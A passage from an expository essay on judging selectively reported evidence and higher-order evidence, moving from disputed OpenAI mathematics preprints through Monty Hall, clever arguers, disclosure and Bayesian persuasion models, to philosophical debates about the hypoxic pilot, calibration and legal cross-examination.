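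Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used by two others. Someone could have checked every line of the two later papers, found no new mistake, and still been wrong to accept them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, and that the changes included repaired proofs and corrected claims. The withdrawn and revised papers make up 2.4% of the release. Like a retraction rate, this figure is a minimum, and it reflects only the first days of scrutiny.

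Reports disagree about who found the errors. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it found them in its own audit, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. If OpenAI caught its own mistakes, readers have some reason to trust the papers it left alone, though less if it caught them only after publication.

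Experts have been slow to confirm the results, partly because there are so many. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts related to number theory, his own field, and found seven that seemed relevant and only one with a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. OpenAI's name seems to have affected whether he read the papers at all, which is a sensible use of an author's name when nobody has time to read everything. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the results without Lean proofs.

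An endorsement from other mathematicians would help, but it isn't clear that OpenAI has one. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said the company's new advisory group had confirmed the breakthroughs. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the group had not endorsed the findings, though it said the batch included solutions to hundreds of open questions.

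By late November, one of the most prominent results in the release, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, was still in doubt. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, said that the result had simplified his research but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof yet. 72news.ru reported that it had not yet passed verification. Until the proof is verified, anything Kim builds on the result depends partly on how often OpenAI's model is right.

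A Lean proof may also cover less of a paper than readers assume. The main claim of another OpenAI paper, published on 24 November, concerns how fast computers can multiply matrices. The computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that the paper also contained an intermediate result that would be a major discovery on its own. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, the Lean code covers part of the matrix result, but nobody has fully verified the intermediate result in Lean. Lean also cannot confirm how a proof was produced. OpenAI said that a single agent had produced nearly every paper in the October release from a single prompt, and Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model.

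Readers have even less to go on when they can't see the argument. In late October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, a question about the mathematical foundations of particle physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. They wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it. Everyone else could judge the claim only by the record of the company and its model.

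The formally verified results from October are part of that record, and they are evidence that the model can prove difficult theorems. They are weaker evidence about the manuscripts without Lean proofs. If some of those manuscripts lack a Lean proof because an attempt to write one revealed a mistake, the unverified group will contain more errors than we would expect from the verified papers.

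## Arguments built from selected evidence

A reader can confirm every premise of the bridge piece and still be misled if its author left out the council's repair contract. So screening off can fail when someone has chosen the evidence to convince the reader. A game show gives the clearest example of why.

### Two hosts

A contestant faces three closed doors, one of which hides a prize. She picks door 1. The host then opens door 2, which has nothing behind it, and offers to let her switch to door 3. This is the Monty Hall problem, which Steve Selvin described in a letter to the *American Statistician* in 1975, according to Wikipedia's *Monty Hall problem*.

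One hypothetical host knows where the prize is and always opens an empty door that the contestant has not picked. If there are two such doors, he tosses a coin. Another host does not know where the prize is and opens one of the two remaining doors at random, so he sometimes reveals the prize. The table shows how often each host opens door 2 in 900 games in which the contestant picks door 1.

| Where the prize is | Games | Knowing host opens door 2 | Random host opens door 2 |
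|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Door 2 | 300 | 0 | 150 (reveals the prize) |
| Door 3 | 300 | 300 | 150 |

With the knowing host, the contestant sees an empty room behind door 2 in 450 games, and the prize is behind door 3 in 300 of them, so switching wins with probability 2/3. With the random host, she sees an empty room there in 300 games, and switching wins in 150 of them, so the probability is 1/2. Searching the room would not tell her which host had opened the door. The probabilities differ because the knowing host is twice as likely to open door 2 when the prize is behind door 3 as when it is behind door 1, a likelihood ratio of 2, while the random host is equally likely to open it in both cases, a ratio of 1.

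Whether switching doors helps in the Monty Hall problem depends on the host's rule. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize, switching always loses. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) thought that refusing to switch is defensible when nobody has told the contestant the rule, because the host might offer the switch only when he stands to gain.

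### Reporting protocols

In statistics, a protocol is a rule for what someone will reveal in each situation. Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, distinguish a "naive" list of possibilities, which covers only where the prize might be, from a "sophisticated" one, which also covers what the host would have done in each case. Crossing door 2 off the naive list always leaves each of the other doors with a probability of 1/2. This is the right answer when the report is equally probable in every situation it leaves open, a condition called coarsening at random. The random host meets this condition, but the knowing host does not.

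Sometimes no rule for choosing what to reveal would make it right to take every report at face value. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) discusses a die whose roller reveals either that the result is between 1 and 4 or that it is between 3 and 6. A listener who takes the report at face value will put the chance of a 3 or a 4 at 1/2, whichever report she hears. But if 1/2 were right after either report, it would also have been right before she heard one, when the chance was in fact 1/3. If the roller tosses a coin to choose whenever both reports are true, the chance is still 1/3 after either report.

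The statistician Glenn Shafer argued in 1985 that people may change a probability after learning something only if a protocol had already identified it as a thing they might learn. Bayesians commonly reply that people should take into account everything they have learned, including the fact that they learned it. *Comment* (Shafer 2021) argues that this reply already assumes a protocol, and that leaving the assumption implicit is "deceptive" because people often cannot supply a probability model for everything they might be told. A newspaper reader, for example, can't list all the articles that the consultant might have written instead.

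Rough knowledge of how evidence was selected can be enough to act on, though it won't always give a precise credence. Suppose the contestant in the Monty Hall problem knows that the host always reveals an empty door, but not how he chooses when both of the other doors are empty. Her chance of winning by switching is then somewhere between 1/2 and 1, so switching never hurts her chances.

### The clever arguer

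Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Bottom Line*, applies similar reasoning to advocates. He imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. Certain signs, such as a blue stamp, are more common on boxes with diamonds. The owner of box B outbids the owner of box A for the services of a clever arguer. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with signs that favour B and ignores those that favour A. Yudkowsky says that the conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more, and that nothing the arguer writes above it can change this. A curious inquirer who listed all the signs first would have written a conclusion that depended on the boxes.

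This is right about the bottom line, provided the owners know nothing about their boxes. But the audience also hears the lines above it, and someone who didn't know about the blue stamp has learned something relevant. The sequel, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, considers an arguer who must tell the truth but can leave some of it out. If listeners took each statement at face value, he could make them believe anything, given enough signs to choose from. Yudkowsky's solution is for listeners to update on the fact that someone who selects evidence this way made the statement, which is different evidence from the stamp itself.

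He illustrates the difference with a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with each possibility equally likely at the start. Someone tosses it ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. If the speaker decided in advance to report those three tosses, whatever they showed, a listener's credence that the coin favours heads should rise from 0.50 to 0.89. If the speaker named every head there was, the other seven tosses were tails, and it should fall to 0.06. Films of the three tosses would confirm the announcement in both cases.

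The next table follows a speaker who names every head, one at a time and in random order.

| Heads named | Credence at face value | Credence if there may be more | Credence once the speaker has finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

In the comments on the essay, Yudkowsky described the same pattern for the clever arguer. The probability that box B holds the diamond rises with each point he makes, then falls sharply when he says "Therefore", because the audience learns that he has no more points. Another commenter noted that listeners may find out sooner, since weak early points suggest that he has nothing better. The same commenter said that if lightning killed the arguer before he gave any reasons, the probability should stay at almost exactly one half. Hiring an advocate doesn't make a claim less likely to be true.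 An advocate's omissions count against the claim only if he had the chance to speak and would have used any better point he had.

A true statement in favour of a claim can therefore be a reason to believe it less. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* uses this reasoning to defend people who become more confident after hearing arguments against their view, a reaction that psychologists call the backfire effect and usually regard as irrational. If a critic attacks a belief with a weak argument, and would surely have used a strong one if any existed, the weakness of the attack is evidence for the belief. This defence fails if the critic is bad at arguing. It also fails if he secretly supports the belief, as one of Yudkowsky's commenters pointed out, because he could then argue badly on purpose. So the listener needs to know an arguer's real motive to tell whether his omissions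 are evidence for or against the belief.

Both essays warn against using this reasoning to dismiss unwelcome arguments. Someone annoyed by an opponent's case probably knows her own side's best points, so she has no reason to think he is hiding others. She should therefore give his facts full weight. The reasoning applies mainly to people hearing about an issue for the first time and from one side.

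### Disclosure when the buyer is sceptical

An advocate may do better to reveal everything if the audience treats silence as a bad sign. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved such a result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product. He can conceal any of them but can't misreport them, and he earns more when the buyer buys more. In equilibrium, where each side responds as well as possible to the other, the buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is bad, so he discloses everything that matters to her decision.

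Restaurants with hygiene scores from 0 to 5 show how this works. A restaurant that scored 5 will display its certificate in the window. Customers can then infer that a restaurant with no certificate on display scored 4 at most, so those that scored 4 display theirs to avoid being taken for something worse. The same reasoning applies to the 3s, and so on down, until only the restaurants that scored 0 have nothing to gain by displaying their certificates. Economists call this unravelling. Customers can read or infer every score, even though each restaurant acts only in its own interest.

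The argument needs several assumptions, and most of them are doubtful for a newspaper article or a scientific paper:

- **The statements must be verifiable.** Disclosure must also cost next to nothing, since otherwise silence might mean only that speaking was too expensive.

- **The buyer must be able to detect withholding.** Milgrom notes that his buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Suppose instead that half of 1,000 products are good and that a random half of the products have been through a test that identifies the good ones. Sellers with good results publish them, and everyone else stays silent. The silent group then contains 250 good products that nobody tested and all 500 bad ones, so a buyer who meets silence should think the product one third likely to be good. The sellers who hide bad results benefit from the company of those who have none.

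- **The buyer must have time for all the data.** Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a fixed number of items, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports that number of his most favourable ones.

- **The buyer must actually be sceptical.** Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, report that in earlier experiments people were not sceptical enough about what others had withheld, which stopped the unravelling.

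An author who never looked for a repair contract will write the same article as one who found it and left it out. The reader should take the omission into account without treating it as proof of dishonesty.

Competition between advocates can make up for some of these failures. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated decision-maker who knows which facts are relevant and what the parties want may not need competition. For someone who lacks this knowledge, competition is generally not enough, but it can replace some or all of the missing knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. However, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, showed that when disclosure is costly, an extra source can leave the audience worse off, because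 each source may disclose less if it expects others to speak.

### A prosecutor with nothing to hide

Disclosure models assume that the evidence already exists, but an advocate can also choose which evidence to create. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, consider a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides whom to question and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge considers it equally bad to convict an innocent defendant and to acquit a guilty one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. She and the prosecutor both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

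With no investigation, she would acquit everyone. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict the guilty 30%. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and also incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 1,000 defendants:

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result incriminates | 300 | 300 | 600 | 0.5 |
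| Result clears | 0 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

She convicts all 600 (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she sides with the prosecutor when the odds are even). She knows exactly how the investigation works and why he designed it that way, and she gets every probability right. Her credences average out to the 0.3 she started with, since 60% of them are 0.5 and the rest are 0. Bayes' rule guarantees this average, but the prosecutor can choose how the credences spread around it, and he puts as many as possible exactly at the point where she will convict.

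The judge gains nothing from the investigation, because she decides 700 cases correctly and would have decided as many correctly by acquitting everyone. A stricter standard of proof would limit the prosecutor's success. If she convicted only when the probability of guilt was at least 0.9, he could incriminate just 33 of the innocent defendants and obtain 333 convictions. That is still slightly more than the 300 he would get from a perfect investigation, which fits Robertson's finding that a prosecutor benefits even when the judge is extremely averse to losses, as long as he doesn't underestimate her aversion.

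Knowing a source's motives does not always protect people from manipulation, though they often suppose it does. The judge knows the prosecutor's motive and still convicts twice as many people as she would after a perfect investigation. Distrusting him more would not help her. Once she knows the design and the result, his motive gives her no further evidence of guilt or innocence, because an impartial official who ran the same tests would have got the same results. If she did not know the design, however, his motive would be a good reason to suspect that the tests incriminate many innocent people. A reader who discovers that a drug company paid for a trial usually does not know the design either, and her best response is to find out how often the trial would have favoured a useless drug.

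### Searching for the missing side

A reader who suspects selection can look for what the author left out. Suppose the bridge reader thinks a repair contract is 30% likely, and would put the probability that the bridge will become unsafe at 0.2 with a contract and 0.9 without one (the figures are invented). An impartial engineer who knew of a contract would mention it, so if he knows the council's plans and doesn't mention one, her credence should be 0.9. The ferry company's consultant would keep quiet either way, so after reading his version, her credence should be 0.69.

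She then searches the council's minutes. If she finds a contract, her credence should be 0.2 whoever wrote the piece. If she finds nothing, her credence on the consultant's version should rise to 0.78 if the search had a 50% chance of finding an existing contract, and to 0.87 if it had a 90% chance. The second figure is three points below her credence on the engineer's version. For this kind of omission, the author's identity matters less the more likely the search was to find the missing evidence if it existed.

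The search has to use sources that the author does not control. Checking the consultant's own references would confirm his facts but reveal none of his omissions. Listening to the opposing advocate is often the quickest alternative, and courts depend on it because one side or the other usually has a motive to present any given piece of evidence. Read the Sequences says that two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes, but that real problems often have many sides. The two advocates may also want to hide the same fact. If the ferry company wants the bridge closed and a builder wants the contract to replace it, neither will mention that a cheap repair would do.

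Her own habits can also undermine the search. In *The Bottom Line*, a driver hears his brakes squeal, doesn't want to pay for new ones, and looks for reasons why the car might not need fixing. A reader who searches for omissions only when she dislikes a conclusion, or stops at the first thing that suits her, is selecting evidence just as the consultant did. She would do better to decide beforehand where to look and for how long, and to do the same for the engineer's version. If the council signed the contract in a closed meeting, even that search will miss it, so the consultant's motive remains a reason for her to be less confident.

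## Evidence that the reader may be judging badly

The bridge reader may find out what the consultant left out by searching the council's minutes, but she can't learn from them whether she followed his argument. If she read the piece after a sleepless night, she may have been unable to tell a bad argument from a good one. Philosophers usually discuss this kind of doubt using the case of Aisha, a pilot who calculates at high altitude that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii.

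In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Aisha knows that her instruments support one answer about the fuel to a degree of 0.99, but she has to calculate which one. The thin air puts her at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, and pilots at that height get such calculations right only 50% of the time.

A shortage of oxygen in the pilot's brain doesn't burn fuel, but it matters to Aisha because she can get from the gauges to an answer only by calculating. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, and there is a 50% chance that she picked the one her instruments support, the chance that she has enough fuel is:

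0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.50

At a lower altitude, where pilots were right 80% of the time, the same calculation would give 0.79. The calculation treats Aisha's conclusion like a stranger's report, as if she had no other evidence. But she has the instruments in front of her, and they still support her conclusion.

Her altitude is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone has gathered or assessed the first-order evidence, here the instrument readings. When higher-order evidence makes a belief unreasonable, philosophers call the result higher-order defeat. Ye uses a murder case in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* to show how this differs from ordinary undermining. A detective concludes from fingerprints and witness statements that Jack is the murderer. If the detective learns that someone planted the fingerprints and that the witnesses have poor eyesight, Jack's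 guilt is no longer the best explanation of the evidence. If the detective instead learns that a drug has made their judgments in murder cases as random as a coin toss, Jack's guilt still explains the fingerprints just as well. The drug would cast the same doubt on a conclusion that Jack was innocent.

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio has developed the resulting puzzle, which is clearest when the evidence entails the conclusion. Suppose the readings logically guarantee that Aisha has enough fuel. Her total evidence still guarantees this when her altitude is added to the readings. She therefore ought to believe she has enough if people ought to believe what their evidence entails, but she ought not to if the warning matters.

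### Whether a judgment replaces its evidence

Weatherson puts the problem in terms of screening off. Someone has evidence, judges on that basis that a claim is true, and knows that she has made this judgment. He sees three options for what evidence she now has:

1. She has two pieces of evidence, the original evidence and the fact that she judged as she did.
2. She has one, because the evidence screens off the judgment.
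3. She has one, because the judgment screens off the evidence.

Counting both Aisha's judgment and the evidence looks like double counting, because she based the judgment only on the evidence. One way to avoid this is to let the evidence screen off the judgment, which amounts to Yudkowsky's view of authority with the reader as her own authority. Another is to let the judgment screen off the evidence, which makes Aisha's worry easy to explain. If all she has left is the fact that she reached a conclusion, then learning that pilots at her altitude reach conclusions no better than chance leaves her no reason to believe it.

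Weatherson thinks several well-known views depend on this last option, above all Adam Elga's equal-weight view of disagreement. It applies when a person disagrees with someone she considered just as likely as herself to be right. Elga says she should be as confident that she is right as she would have been before thinking the question through, knowing only the circumstances of the disagreement. In an example of Christensen's, two friends who have been right equally often in past disagreements split a restaurant bill with a 20% tip. This time one calculates that each share is $42, and the other calculates $45. On the equal-weight view, each should think the two answers about equally likely.

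Weatherson supposes that the bill was $70, so the right answer is $35 plus $7, or $42. If the friend who got $42 may still use the bill as evidence, he can infer that the other friend has made a mistake and is not his equal on this sum. Even if he still treats her as his equal, their two answers cancel out and the bill remains as evidence, so he should favour $42. The equal-weight view therefore holds only if his judgment has replaced the bill as evidence.

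A defender could say that the friend's verdict also weakens the bill's support for $42. Weatherson replies that this kind of doubt undermines the belief that the evidence supports the conclusion, and that people don't need this belief to make the most basic inferences. If they did, they would need a further belief to justify relying on it, and so on forever. This reply is more convincing for a one-line sum than for a long argument, and Weatherson accepts that in most cases such a doubt does make the conclusion unjustified.

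Weatherson has two objections to the idea that judgments screen off evidence, one of which concerns action. Christensen imagines a medical resident who prescribes a drug and is then told by a nurse that she has been awake for 36 hours. If the patient were critically ill, the resident would have a moral duty to get someone else to check the dose, and Christensen takes this to show that she should be less confident in her prescription. Weatherson answers that the duty may come from medical ethics, which might require a doctor to know that a drug is right and to know that she knows it.

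Weatherson then reverses the case. Helen is 12 hours into a shift, when doctors tend to be too cautious. She is immune to this tendency but has no reason to think so. She judges that a patient should probably have 100 micrograms of a drug, although further tests would rule out conditions in which it would harm him. If her judgment had replaced the medical evidence, she should apparently reason that when an overcautious doctor says "probably", the drug is more likely to be right than the word suggests, and skip the tests. Weatherson considers skipping them a terrible breach of good practice.

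The case is weaker than it looks, because Helen could become more confident and still order the tests. Suppose harming the patient would be 30 times as bad as making him wait (an invented figure). She should then prescribe only if she is more than about 97% confident, so correcting for her caution would not change her decision if it only raised her confidence from 85% to 90%. Still, anyone who accepts the thesis must accept that a large enough correction would justify prescribing, even though the patient's symptoms had not changed.

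Weatherson's other objection is that this view leads to a regress. If Aisha's judgment replaces her evidence, she can make a new judgment based on it, and the new one should replace the old. A third should then replace the second, and so on, so she never reaches evidence she is allowed to use.

He considers two ways to stop this. The regress would be harmless if rational people made only judgments that they would repeat on learning that they had made them. To show that this asks too much, he imagines being slightly overconfident about baseball and knowing it, so that a credence of x should really be:

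x + sin(2πx)/50

For instance, a credence of 0.75 should be 0.73. Only credences of 0, 0.5 and 1 need no correction, so he could never settle on a sensible figure for a team that usually wins.

The other way to stop the regress is to correct only the first judgment. Weatherson finds this unmotivated. Suppose two people know that a basket holds two apples and two oranges, but disagree about whether that makes four pieces of fruit or five. Two onlookers disagree about how the pair should respond. Under Elga's version of the stopping rule, the person who says four should give way a little, but the onlooker with the right theory should stand firm. Weatherson thinks it should be the other way round, because the onlookers' question is much harder.

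A better reason to stop after one correction is that the evidence of bias usually concerns uncorrected judgments. A baseball fan whose past guesses were overconfident has reason to move from 0.75 to 0.73, but he has no record of how his corrected guesses turn out. Repeating the correction ten times would take him to about 0.58, though his evidence justified only one step. Weatherson avoids this reply by stipulating that the bias affects whatever credence the fan ends up with, which few people have reason to believe about themselves.

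### What the pilot should think

| Position | Does Aisha have enough fuel? | Did she reason well? | What is hard to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadfast | Almost certainly | Yes | She dismisses a serious warning |
| Level-splitting | Almost certainly | Perhaps not | She relies on a conclusion that she may have reached by chance |
| Calibration | The chances are about even | Perhaps not | She sets aside good evidence |

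According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Kelly tentatively defended a steadfast view of disagreement in 2005. Michael Titelbaum later argued that people can never be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires in their situation, and Declan Smithies argued that an ideally rational person would always know what her evidence supports. On these views, Aisha's instruments justify both her belief about the fuel and her belief that she read them correctly. The obvious problem is that a pilot who reasoned like this might set off across the Pacific with a plane full of passengers. Whiting, in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, also doubts that people with ordinary limits always have access to reasons strong enough to defeat a misleading warning. Smithies agrees that a real pilot falls short of his ideal, and thinks the best she can do is believe that she has enough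 fuel while doubting that her evidence supports this.

Level-splitters recommend that mismatch to everyone. They hold that Aisha should base her belief about the fuel on the gauges and her belief about her reasoning on the altitude. Lasonen-Aarnio reaches this position by asking what rule could require people to give up well-supported beliefs when warned that they may be reasoning badly. People can get such warnings about their use of any rule, including that one, so either the exceptions go on forever or they end in a rule that no warning can defeat. But if some rule is immune to warnings, she sees no reason why the ordinary rule of following the gauges shouldn't be immune too.

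The mismatch can lead to strange behaviour. Sophie Horowitz points out that if Aisha did many calculations at that altitude and trusted each result, she could check her answers against her current beliefs, find that she had been right every time, and conclude that hypoxia doesn't affect her. Whiting describes a detective who believes that a butler is innocent and that this belief is irrational. The detective decides to let the butler go, then advises colleagues to prevent the release. Lasonen-Aarnio can partly explain what is wrong here. Aisha's belief may be correct, but it shows a tendency to ignore warnings, and pilots with that tendency will usually come to harm.

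A milder mismatch may be unavoidable, however. Dorst (2020), in a survey also called *Higher-Order Evidence*, describes someone who hears an argument in public debate, perhaps that a universal basic income is affordable. People repeat bad arguments because they seem good, so the bad ones that reach her tend to be hard to recognize. In his simple model, if the argument is good, she should be 80% confident that it is good, and if it is bad, she should be 40% confident that it is good. Suppose it is good. She should then think there is an 80% chance that the right level of confidence is 80% and a 20% chance that it is 40%, which makes her best estimate of the right level 72%. If she lowered her confidence to match that estimate, she would be less confident than she should be.

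Partly because of cases like this, many calibrationists say that people should match their confidence to their reliability rather than to their estimates of what is rational. Christensen, Paulina Sliwa and Horowitz, and Miriam Schoenfield have worked on versions of this approach. A crude version would set Aisha's credence at 50%, the success rate of pilots at her altitude. A better version also uses what she knew beforehand. If she was 80% sure that she had enough fuel before she looked at the gauges, and her calculation is worthless, her credence should return to 80%.

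Calibration has theoretical drawbacks. It requires Aisha to set aside evidence she still has, under a principle philosophers call Independence. Kelly objects that calibration is too lenient, because someone who reasoned badly and then allowed for hypoxia would end up with the same credence as someone who had reasoned perfectly. Christensen replies that the two may share a credence, but only the second has handled every step properly.

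Calibration also applies to itself. If Sam accepts it and then meets equally able philosophers who reject it, calibration requires him to become less sure of it, but doing so gives him less reason to have followed that requirement. Elga answers that a basic rule for forming beliefs has to exempt itself. Christensen thinks that Sam should keep following the rule while doubting it, which brings back the mismatch between levels. Christensen also holds that nobody in Aisha's position can satisfy every demand of rationality, and that lowering her confidence is merely the best response available.

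Schoenfield once defended calibration by comparing it with planning. Leaving the house at 10:30 may be the best plan to follow, but someone who always runs late does better to plan to leave at 10. Similarly, believing what the gauges support would be the best plan for Aisha if she carried it out perfectly, but if she expects to carry it out badly, she does better to plan to be cautious at high altitude. This seems the right advice for a pilot, though it makes the case for calibration depend on human weakness. It is harder to say whether an ideal reasoner would also heed the warning.

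### Reasoning as an instrument

Bayes' rule handles most ways of losing support for a belief, but it has trouble with evidence that the believer may have reasoned badly. In *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, Schoenfield (2025) uses her own version of the case to explain the problem. A cargo pilot flying from London to Philadelphia gets a message asking whether she has enough fuel to go to Los Angeles instead. Her credence that she has is 0.5. She reads her instruments, which she knows will strongly support either yes or no, reasons well and becomes confident that she can make it. Ground control then tells her, mistakenly, that she has been suffering from hypoxia and that her reasoning has been no better than chance. People who believe in higher-order defeat say her credence should return to about 0.5.

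Standard updating gives a different answer. An ideal Bayesian has done all her thinking before she boards, because she has the logical omniscience that bounded reasoners lack. If these readings really support reaching Los Angeles, she already gave it a high probability on the assumption that she would see them. She also thought that, given the readings, the later condition of her brain would tell her nothing more about how far the plane could fly:

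P(Los Angeles | readings) = high

P(Los Angeles | readings, her conclusion, hypoxia) = high

According to Bayes' rule, she should stay confident after learning all three facts. Before take-off, she would also have expected ignoring such a warning to make her more accurate than heeding it.

This difficulty doesn't arise for someone who sees a wall that looks red and then learns that her colour vision is no better than chance. In her earlier credences, she had already allowed for the possibility that her eyes were faulty, in which case the look of the wall would be no evidence of its colour. She can treat her eyes as an instrument, like a thermometer. When she learns that they are worthless as an instrument, she returns to her starting credence, as did the woman who learned that her friend had chosen the herbal remedy by tossing a coin.

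An obvious repair is to treat reasoning as another instrument and to update on its conclusions by Bayes' rule, like any other reading. The pilot starts with a credence of 0.5 that the instrument readings support the claim that she can reach Los Angeles. She thinks it over and concludes that they do, which raises that credence. A linking principle requires her credence about the fuel to follow her credences about what the evidence supports, so she becomes confident that she can make the trip. When ground control calls, she learns that her reasoning is unreliable, and both credences return to 0.5.

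Schoenfield argues that this account undermines its own starting point. If the pilot should begin at 0.5 about what the readings support, the linking principle implies that the readings alone should leave her at 0.5 about reaching Los Angeles. But then they don't support reaching it, which contradicts the example. One could reply that only the readings together with her conclusion support it, but then it is unclear what she concluded. She can't have concluded that the readings support reaching Los Angeles, because a pilot who had thought this through would know that on their own they support neither answer. Her credence that they do should therefore have started near zero, which leaves nothing for the dial to measure. Schoenfield attributes the problem to the account's using rationality both as what the dial measures and as the set of rules for using the dial.

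Her alternative keeps the instrument but drops the idea that the pilot is uncertain about rationality. Someone's credence could mean two things. An instantaneous credence is roughly the opinion the person would give within five seconds, and a reflective credence is the one the person would reach after careful and unlimited thought. Before take-off, the pilot's instantaneous credence that she could reach Los Angeles given such readings is 0.5, while her reflective credence is already high. She finds out what her reflective opinion is by reasoning, and she becomes confident because she normally treats that opinion as an expert's. After the call from ground control, she no longer trusts the opinions she forms on this flight, and her instantaneous credence returns to 0.5. On this view, she was only ever unsure what she would think after reflection and how far to trust it, and these are ordinary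 facts about a person.

Reflective credences don't obey Bayes' rule. Schoenfield explains why by comparing them to "paper-credences", the opinions that someone would have after reading every piece of paper within arm's reach. A person within reach of an unread newspaper that predicts rain has a high paper-credence in rain, but loses it when somebody moves the newspaper across the room. Similarly, hypoxia prevents the pilot from reaching the conclusions that clear thinking would produce.

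Schoenfield calls this a rough sketch and doesn't claim that it shows how an ideal reasoner would respond. It fits most readers well, because they don't know what they will think of an argument until they have worked through it. It also suggests a limit on the earlier calculations about a reader who approves of 90% of good arguments and 30% of the rest. Those calculations treat the reader's approval as an instrument reading. Schoenfield's objection doesn't apply to them if a "good" argument is one with some feature that the reader might simply fail to notice, such as a proof without gaps, but it would apply if "good" meant that the reader would be rational to believe the conclusion.

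Elmitt (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that Bayes' rule still works in most cases. Brian Hedden and Dorst have argued that almost all evidence is partly higher-order, so if the rule failed for all higher-order evidence, it would fail almost everywhere. Elmitt argues that this conclusion rests on confusing two kinds of higher-order evidence.

### When an origin is a warning about the reader

Schoenfield begins her paper with challenges such as "You're just an atheist because you were raised by atheists", and Ye classifies all evidence about a belief's origin as higher-order evidence. It helps a reader judging an argument to separate facts about its author from facts about herself. The consultant's pay gives the bridge reader, like every other reader, a reason to suspect a missing contract or a doubtful figure, but it doesn't suggest that she misread the crack records. If she read the piece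 at the end of a 36-hour shift, her fatigue bears on her competence, but a rested reader of the same page can ignore it.

Tiredness would have counted equally against the opposite verdict, but a personal stake wouldn't. Suppose she owns shares in the ferry company. The shares may make her too ready to believe that the bridge is unsafe, so if she believes it, she has grounds to check her reasoning. If she concludes instead that the bridge is sound, her verdict is more credible because it goes against her interest.

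The invented figures from the earlier example show how much a warning of this kind should lower her confidence. When she judged with her usual accuracy, a favourable inspection raised her credence in a claim from 0.50 to 0.65. If tiredness makes her approve of 60% of bad arguments instead of 30%, a favourable inspection should raise it only to 0.56. If she is so tired that she would approve of 90% of arguments, good or bad alike, it should stay at 0.50. She can recover most of the lost confidence by rereading the piece after a night's sleep. Christensen's resident lowers her confidence only until she has rechecked her work, and Aisha could descend and redo her sums.

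A critic who traces a belief to a bad source may show that the belief is unreliable without showing that the believer reasoned badly. Dorst gives the example of a person who believes a textbook without knowing that it is full of fabrications. She ends up with many false beliefs, but she was reasonable to trust the book. He contrasts her with someone who blindly believes a crackpot's emails about the future when, against all the evidence, the crackpot can foresee it. That person's beliefs are reliably true but entirely irrational.

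### Cross-examination

Lawyers routinely attack the origins of testimony. De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026), in *Higher-order evidence and legal cross-examination*, argue that cross-examination aims mainly at higher-order defeat. After a witness testifies, the lawyer usually challenges the testimony without offering new evidence about who committed the crime. She might show, for example, that the street was too dark for anyone to recognise a face, which would count equally against testimony that cleared the defendant. De Benedetto and Peruzzi match four trials to four theories of how higher-order evidence defeats a belief.

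| How the defeat is supposed to work | Trial | What the defence brought out |
|---|---|---|
| It sets some of the evidence aside | *R v Turnbull*, England | The witness had only a brief view of the suspect, from a distance and under dim street lights |
| It cuts the link between the evidence and the conclusion | The Colmenares case, Colombia | Records placed a supposed eyewitness at work elsewhere that night |
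| It outweighs the evidence with reasons for distrust | O. J. Simpson, United States | The detective who found a bloody glove had denied using a racial slur, but tapes showed that he had used it |
| It removes the competence needed to use the evidence | The "Port Hope 8", Canada | A witness had been very drunk, and his first statement to the police left out the remark that later incriminated the accused |

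Some of these matches are loose. In the English case, as De Benedetto and Peruzzi describe it, the judge told the jury to treat the identification with caution, which is different from setting it aside. The Colombian work records are direct evidence that the man was not at the scene. The Simpson jury gave no reasons for its verdict, so the claim that one consideration outweighed another in the jurors' minds is a guess.

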